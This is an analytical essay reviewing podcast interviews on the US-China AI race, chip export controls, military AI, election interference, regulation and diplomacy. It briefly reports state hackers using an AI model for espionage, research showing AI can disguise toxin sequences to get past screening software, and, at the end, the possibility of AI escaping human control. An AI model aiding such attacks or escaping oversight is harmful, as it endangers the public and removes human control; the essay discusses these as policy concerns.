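Graylin was in China when the restrictions on Huawei and on chipmaking equipment began. He told Lindsay that the next day the government called all his friends in the semiconductor business to offer money and help in finding customers. Later, officials required data centres to buy some of their chips from Chinese suppliers. This gave companies whose products were three to five years out of date revenue to spend on better ones.

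This is first-hand evidence that the controls changed how Chinese officials and buyers behaved, and it fits Segal's account of professors under pressure to help industry. It does not show that China would have been content to keep importing without the controls. Mallaby dated its efforts to 2000, and Beijing published its Made in China 2025 plan years before the first restrictions on Huawei. The controls seem to have helped Chinese chipmakers mostly by increasing demand, since they gained customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

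Graylin gave DeepSeek as an example of what this pressure can produce, calling it the joint work of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Its parent, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that used computers to trade. When Xi restricted this kind of trading, High-Flyer had an idle cluster of about a thousand GPUs and turned to AI. American visa policy kept top graduates of Tsinghua and Peking universities in China, where DeepSeek could hire them. The chip controls then left it with weakened GPUs, so its engineers had to use them more efficiently, through quantisation and "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of a large model for each word.

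The visa argument is the most troubling for Washington. In 2023 Scharre told Lindsay that cutting off the flow of Chinese talent would be one of the biggest mistakes the United States could make. The rest of the story is a little too simple. High-Flyer had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the 2022 controls, so it already had a large supply, and Google researchers had been using mixtures of experts since 2017. Segal also pointed to work culture, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript. Large Chinese technology companies expected people to work from nine to nine, six days a week, whereas DeepSeek reportedly let them pursue side projects. Scarcity probably did push DeepSeek's engineers towards efficiency, but every other Chinese laboratory faced the same pressure.

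Graylin's newest example was a food-delivery company, presumably Meituan, that had just released a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. He said the company had trained it entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips, and that this changed what Americans thought they knew about their advantage. The number of chips is plausible, since it is about a sixteenth of the AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025. If the claim is right, a Chinese company has trained a large model on Huawei chips, which DeepSeek could not do with R2. Graylin also said the model was as large as Anthropic's Opus, but Anthropic has not published Opus's size, and parameter count is a poor guide to quality anyway.

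### The chips China turned down

The controls rest on the idea that China badly wants American chips. When Trump offered the H200 in December 2025, critics in Washington said he was giving away America's lead, but Beijing declined the offer. Graylin estimated that the H200 was about twice as good as anything Huawei was making, and argued that a country trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would have bought a chip that was even 5 per cent better. "You're only running a race if you're trying to get to the same endpoint," he said. China preferred to keep the market for its own four or five chip designers, and accepted a delay of perhaps a few months in its models.

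Mallaby has been right so far. McGuire told him in early 2026 that he had no doubt some H200s would go to China, but in November the government's records still showed none shipped. The refusal is good evidence of Beijing's priorities but weaker evidence of what Chinese AI companies want. The Council on Foreign Relations notes to McGuire's interview list a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese officials were urging firms to avoid an Nvidia chip, which would have been unnecessary if the firms had no interest in it. The same firms rent Nvidia chips abroad and buy smuggled ones. Beijing may also want its own chips because it expects a long contest, in which it would be risky to rely on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

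Graylin also cited the AI Plus plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, as evidence of different aims. He described it as a drive to get AI into 70 per cent of industry within four or five years and 90 per cent within nine or ten. The plan's targets are more ambitious, at 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and refer to the spread of AI devices and agents. He said that perhaps one or two Chinese laboratories share Silicon Valley's interest in AGI, and that the rest want AI that is good enough to use everywhere.

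China still wants to lead the world in AI. Scharre noted in 2023 that it intended to do so by 2030. In July 2026, according to Mallaby, Xi gave a major speech on making China the world's top supplier of AI. So the two governments do compete, but Beijing seems to want customers and factories more than the first AGI.

### What it would mean to win

Lindsay has asked four guests some version of this question over three years. He usually points out that technology spreads and that companies such as Kodak once looked unbeatable.

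| Guest | What would winning mean? | What is a lead worth? |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre, March 2023 | There is no finish, but countries that adapt slowly fall behind | Power, for a country that also finds the best uses |
| Segal, February 2025 | Probably nothing like reaching the Moon first, since nobody knows where AI will end up | A short-lived advantage |
| McGuire, November 2025 | Staying as far ahead as possible and putting AI to work in the economy and the armed forces | Possibly far greater military reach than any rival |
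| Graylin, mid-2026 | Very little, unless both countries want the same thing | A week or two at the top of a benchmark, for 10 to 100 times the follower's cost |

All four think that using AI matters at least as much as inventing it, and none describes a point at which the race would be won. Even McGuire, the strongest supporter of the controls, wants a lead for its own sake. Lindsay objected that America's technical lead in nuclear weapons had given it little leverage over the Soviet Union, since each side could destroy the other. McGuire agreed about nuclear weapons but thought that precision munitions and the ability to send forces anywhere had given the United States real advantages, especially after the Cold War.

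McGuire and Graylin disagree about whether a lead in AI can grow by itself. If AI systems can design better AI systems, a country that is six months ahead may soon be two years ahead. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Graylin rejected this, arguing that intelligence is useless without information. He said that someone with an IQ of a million who had spent a lifetime in a room watching game shows would know very little about the world, and that new knowledge requires experiments, which take time. This is persuasive about medicine or materials, but less so about AI research, where the experiments run on computers and the number of chips largely determines how many a laboratory can run. In AI research, then, the need for experiments makes hardware important, although Graylin thinks Washington overrates it.

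McGuire told Mallaby that the gap might already be widening as models helped to improve themselves, but he expected China to keep improving too. Chinese companies can distil American models, and can learn more from them as they improve. Companies that can copy so cheaply will be hard to leave behind, though they will still need chips to serve their customers.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Spillover* returned to the subject that summer with *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, in which Mallaby argued that Washington was trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims partly conflict. In August, he and his co-host Rebecca Patterson compared talent, capital, energy and public support in *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, and questioned whether American success is inevitable.

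Schneider would measure the AI race by how much AI a country can run, which puts the United States far ahead. Mallaby objected that companies outside China can run a strong Chinese open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, on American clouds, where China's chip shortage doesn't limit its use. American labs lose the customers who choose it, and they need that revenue to pay for their next models.

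## AI in war and intelligence, and rules for AI

McGuire thought that when two AI systems fight, the better one might simply win. The guests who specialise in warfare talked more about whether such systems work outside the laboratory and who is responsible for what they do. They also disagreed about how new any of this is.

### Industrial revolution or slow evolution

In his 2023 Council on Foreign Relations interview, Scharre predicted that AI would change war as much as industrialisation did. Machine guns, railways, submarines and aircraft made the world wars far more destructive. He expected AI to change the mental side of war, with armed forces taking in more information, making sense of it sooner and acting faster.

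Scharre's best example was a 2020 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A small company called Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin in the final, and its program then fought a human fighter pilot in a simulator. The program won every fight, though Scharre gave the score as 15–0 and DARPA reported only five fights. It used head-on gunshots, which leave a human only a split second to aim and are banned in training because they are so dangerous. Scharre didn't mention that the program also had the advantage of receiving the other aircraft's exact position from the simulator. In 2023 the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled F-16 against one flown by a human pilot, but did not say which won.

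In Scharre's other story, people beat the AI. DARPA spent a week training a detector on video of Marines walking. It then put the detector on a robot at an intersection and challenged the Marines to reach it unnoticed from 300 metres away. All of them succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, one crept under a cardboard box, and another covered himself in fir branches. A real enemy would behave more like these Marines than like the pilot, who had to fight under conditions that suited the program. More varied training images would probably have helped the detector spot the Marine under the box, but then someone would look for a disguise that the images didn't cover.

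Andrew Reddie, who founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, thought military AI "more of an evolution than a revolution". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Impact of AI on Warfare, With Andrew Reddie*, he said armed forces had used such tools for decades to find patterns in data, and more recently to predict when equipment would need maintenance. The new interest was in "decision support", which means using AI to combine information for a commander. Satellite images, ground radar and spies' reports often sit in separate systems, partly because American intelligence agencies don't share information well. Reddie hesitated to call the resulting decisions "better", since the software mainly offers faster decisions based on more data. Mistakes about targets kill people, whereas a wrong delivery date leaves mechanics waiting two days for parts.

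Reddie took the same view of Lavender, a program Israel used to select targets in Gaza. American nuclear planners started with a fixed list of targets and later moved to menus of options for the president, and AI adds options to such menus. It can also search for the targets that put the fewest civilians at risk. Reddie therefore blamed the threshold people had set for choosing a target rather than "the AI-ness".

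He is right that people set the threshold, but software can make a loose threshold much deadlier. Israeli officers told *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army disputed their account. If it is accurate, the speed of the software was part of the problem, because analysts working by hand could hardly have produced such a long list.

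Scharre and Reddie disagree less than it seems, because Reddie compares each tool with the one before it, while Scharre considers the combined effects of many tools over decades. Small changes can add up to a large one, as when factories installed electric motors one at a time.

### People in the loop

Reddie objected to treating autonomous weapons as a future problem. He cited SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, which counted 55 to 80 autonomous systems already in use. The best example is missile defence, which could not work if it had to wait for a person.

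With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without either check. One weapon can combine these arrangements. Reddie described a pilot in charge of several drones that fly to their targets by themselves. The pilot takes over only to decide whether to fire.

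Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon under Biden, thinks American leaders cause confusion when they promise always to keep a human in the loop. In his episode of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* series, he said they mean that a person is responsible for each use of force, not that someone watches the weapon until it hits. Nobody supervises a bullet after a soldier fires it. Drone crews could watch their missiles all the way to the target in the war on terrorism because the enemy couldn't jam the signal. A war with China would involve a lot of jamming, so weapons would need more autonomy to work. But an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet, may pick a target that its commander has never seen, so the person formally responsible may have had little control over the result.

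Horowitz worried more about autocracies, because rulers who distrust their people have more reason to replace them with machines. One precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was designed to launch nuclear weapons even if an attack had killed the leaders. Reddie believes Russia has updated the system and still uses it in some form, though specialists disagree about whether it was ever fully automated.

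Lindsay asked why anyone insists on human decisions when people decide so badly. A player in one of Reddie's war games for the State Department had said that his own decision might be no better than the software's. Reddie agreed, and thought people mainly want someone to hold responsible. He had a stronger argument about nuclear weapons. There is no useful record of nuclear decisions for a model to learn from, and he would not trust one invented in war games, including his own. In January 2022, a model trained on thousands of military exercises that did not lead to war would have missed the invasion of Ukraine. American intelligence agencies predicted it partly because they noticed that blood banks near the border were full.

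AI already helps with early warning of a nuclear attack. Reddie feared that designers would send its conclusions straight to decision-makers, bypassing the analysts who know the context, and that the decision-makers might then approve whatever the AI recommended. He wanted China and Russia to match the American promise to leave nuclear decisions to people. Biden and Xi announced such a commitment in November 2024. Rush Doshi, who helped plan Biden's summits, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump and Xi in Beijing, With Rush Doshi* (2026) that the two sides had largely settled it the year before. Russia was not a party to the commitment, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that might prompt it.

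### How the Pentagon buys

In 2006 Raj Shah was flying an F-16 near Iraq's border with Iran without a moving map to show which side he was on, though a rented Cessna could have had one. He and other pilots carried handheld computers with a $100 program instead. Shah later ran the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and Christopher Kirchhoff helped him build it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Silicon Valley and the Future of Warfare*, they explained why the Pentagon had fallen behind. An ordinary contract took 18 to 24 months, about as long as a start-up can last without raising more money. Scharre knew of an AI start-up that had to make a compliance officer one of its first hires and eventually sold itself to General Dynamics.

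Their colleague Lauren Daly found a clause in the defence authorisation act that let the unit sign contracts within 60 days. By August 2024 the Pentagon had bought about $70 billion of goods and services this way. Kirchhoff doubted that this was a big enough change. Replicator, the Pentagon's main programme for cheap autonomous weapons, accounted for about 0.7 per cent of the department's spending on weapons. Shah said everyone favours innovation until they have to decide what to buy less of. Kirchhoff suggested cancelling future aircraft carriers to pay for more autonomous weapons.

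Horowitz, who helped start Replicator, calls the present era one of "precise mass", in which almost any country, and some militias, can afford accurate weapons in quantity. In the Red Sea, the Houthis attacked American ships with drones costing $20,000 to $50,000, and the US Navy fired $2 million missiles to stop them, at least 40 times the price of each drone. These drones don't need large language models, and Horowitz expects AI to bring larger changes later, starting with logistics and paperwork.

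Horowitz graded the Pentagon's progress between C+ and B−. Replicator was meant to field thousands of systems by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds. Congress approved a great deal of money for cheap weapons that summer, but there was little time to spend it before the war with Iran. Lindsay brought Horowitz back for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Missile Shortage, With Michael Horowitz*, which included a news report that Washington had paused arms sales to Taiwan because of concern about its own stocks. Horowitz had warned that expensive weapons would run out quickly in a war between great powers, but the war with Iran raised concern about stocks even though Iran is not a great power.

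Scharre and Shah were too optimistic about the Pentagon's relations with technology companies. Google had left Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, after its employees protested in 2018. Both men thought such disputes were over, since Google and its rivals were working with the armed forces again. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, whose leaders refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

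### Elections and espionage

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Impact on the 2024 U.S. Elections, With Jessica Brandt*, fourteen months before the election, Brandt said she expected AI to worsen four problems that American elections already had. Deepfakes could show events that never happened, floods of unique messages could overwhelm officials, and chatbots could tailor their persuasion to each voter. Worst of all, people might stop believing that anything was true. She thought the public would soon see through fake videos of presidential candidates, and worried more about a fake recording of a local election official.

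The Council on Foreign Relations repeated the interview as *TPI Replay* (2024) on the day of the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. Two days earlier, voters there had received calls in which a copy of Biden's voice told them not to vote. After that, AI did less than many people had feared. US intelligence agencies reported that it was speeding up foreign influence operations but had not transformed them. One of the best-known Russian fakes, a video of someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania, was staged without AI. Brandt's fourth fear is harder to measure, but Trump gave an example when he claimed that a real photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated.

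By November 2025 Brandt had led the government's work against foreign influence, and in her episode of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* series she was more concerned about China than she had been in 2023. She had said then that China was bad at reading foreign societies, but might improve by using AI to measure opinion and test endless versions of a message. She now had evidence of an attempt, because researchers at Vanderbilt University had published documents from a Chinese company, GoLaxy ("Galaxy" in the transcript), that was building profiles of more than 100 members of Congress. Using a company makes it harder to prove that a government is responsible. American agencies need that proof because they may act against foreign operations, but not against what Americans choose to say.

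Brandt expected AI to help both sides in spying. It can translate tens of thousands of captured pages, but it can also recognise a spy by face or gait. In cyberspace, attackers need to succeed only once, but she thought cheaper tools might help defenders more because defence costs more than attack. China had already broken into American telephone networks in a campaign called Salt Typhoon. In another, Volt Typhoon, it had gained access to systems that run water, power and pipelines, probably to deter or slow an American response to a crisis over Taiwan.

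The day after Brandt's interview came out, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. In April 2026 the company restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. This early access provides the defensive benefit Brandt hoped for, but only until attackers have similar models. Doshi estimated the head start over China at six to eight months.

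### Who regulates AI more

Kat Duffy, a technology policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), told Lindsay in February 2024 that companies were largely governing AI in the United States. In CFR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy*, she argued that corporate governance protects investors and can work against everyone else. Congress had not even passed a federal privacy law. At a recent hearing, senators had blamed technology companies for blocking legislation, which she considered an embarrassing admission. She argued that rules need not slow innovation, because clear limits can keep companies from wasting money.

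Duffy was watching two Supreme Court cases. One challenged the Chevron doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The court overturned the doctrine in June 2024, so judges will have more say in interpreting any future AI law. The other, *Murthy v. Missouri*, concerned officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts. The court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not say when persuasion becomes coercion. In 2025, Congress acted on one of Duffy's examples, sexual deepfakes, by requiring platforms to remove them on request.

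Segal called for national standards in February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In December 2025, Trump pursued a national policy by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Graylin said that a new order in 2026 made checks on AI models voluntary, but that within days the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline because of its hacking ability. Graylin considered the system "fairly mandatory", though it covered only security and left out harms such as addiction and bias.

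He also said that China regulates AI more than Europe does. The law supports him on some points.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First AI rules in force | 2022 for recommendation algorithms, 2023 for generative AI | February 2025 for banned uses, August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Checks before launch | Security assessment and registration for chatbots open to the public | None by regulators for most chatbots; checks on high-risk uses start in December 2027 |
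| Reach | Mostly services offered to the public; research and internal company use are exempt | Many private and public uses, including hiring, credit and policing |
| Political content | Must uphold "core socialist values" | No equivalent |
| Liability | Providers answer for content their services generate | Defective software comes under product liability from December 2026 |

China acted earlier than Europe and requires more of companies before they release a chatbot to the public. Europe's law covers more uses and also restricts the state, whereas the Chinese Communist Party, as Scharre pointed out, limits what companies may do with personal data but keeps its own powers to spy. It is therefore too simple to say that China regulates AI more than Europe does. But Graylin was answering the claim that America can't risk having rules because China has none, and that claim is false. Chinese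 companies have to register their models and have still stayed within months of the leading American ones.

### Guardrails with Beijing

Reddie wanted the United States to share some tools for testing AI, even with adversaries. He compared this with the help Washington considered giving Pakistan in the 1990s to keep its nuclear weapons secure. An unreliable Chinese weapon could start a war by accident. AI companies had told him they could share testing methods without revealing how their models work. But testing also makes a rival's weapons more effective. Methods for preventing accidental launches would be safer to share than methods for improving aim.

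American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day Reddie's episode came out. Doshi was disappointed that Beijing sent diplomats who usually handle North America rather than senior people or experts. Speaking as Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026, he hoped for a new dialogue but doubted the value of an emergency line, because China had not answered existing lines after a collision with an American spy plane in 2001 or when its balloon crossed the United States in 2023. He thought Beijing treated such channels as favours it could withdraw.

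Trump and his treasury secretary said the summit produced an agreement to talk about AI security, but there was no joint communiqué. Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, thought the agreement might prove the summit's most important result. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump and Xi Didn't Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*, he compared it with American talks with the Soviet Union after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Some weeks later, Lindsay asked Graylin whether the idea was making progress. Graylin explained why both countries should want it but named no meeting or agreement. In September, Lindsay was still asking guests what an AI dialogue could achieve.

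Graylin proposed hotlines, so that neither government would mistake a terrorist attack for the other's work. He also wanted each government to report weaknesses it found in the other's banks and power grids. Doshi's experience is a reason to doubt that hotlines would work. Volt Typhoon is also a reason to doubt that China would report weaknesses, since it has little incentive to reveal the ones it is exploiting.

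His proposal on biological weapons is more promising. Most machines that synthesise genetic material come from China or the United States, he said, so the two countries could have them block dangerous sequences. Graylin noted that AlphaFold, a protein model small enough to run on a laptop, is already available, so restricting the largest models won't keep such tools from terrorists. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, but other small models design new proteins. Screening would need regular updates, because Microsoft researchers have shown that AI can disguise a toxin's sequence to get past existing screening software.

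Graylin also suggested a joint laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. About 100 laboratories are building similar models, and he thought they could use existing data centres to build one together, then each adapt it for their own customers. That would save compute on training, but not on serving customers, which takes more. Washington would also have to share with China much of what the chip controls are meant to withhold.

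Since 2023 the guests have said very little about AI escaping human control. Reddie and Kirchhoff worried about weapons that malfunction. Reddie imagined an adversary calling to warn that its system was misbehaving, just before the system hit a NATO ally. Graylin said in two sentences that a "terminator scenario" was possible but less likely than misuse by hackers and terrorists, which he considered certain. His comparison leaves out how severe each danger would be. Nobody could recover from a permanent loss of control, as a country can from most cyberattacks, so even a small chance of it might deserve more discussion.
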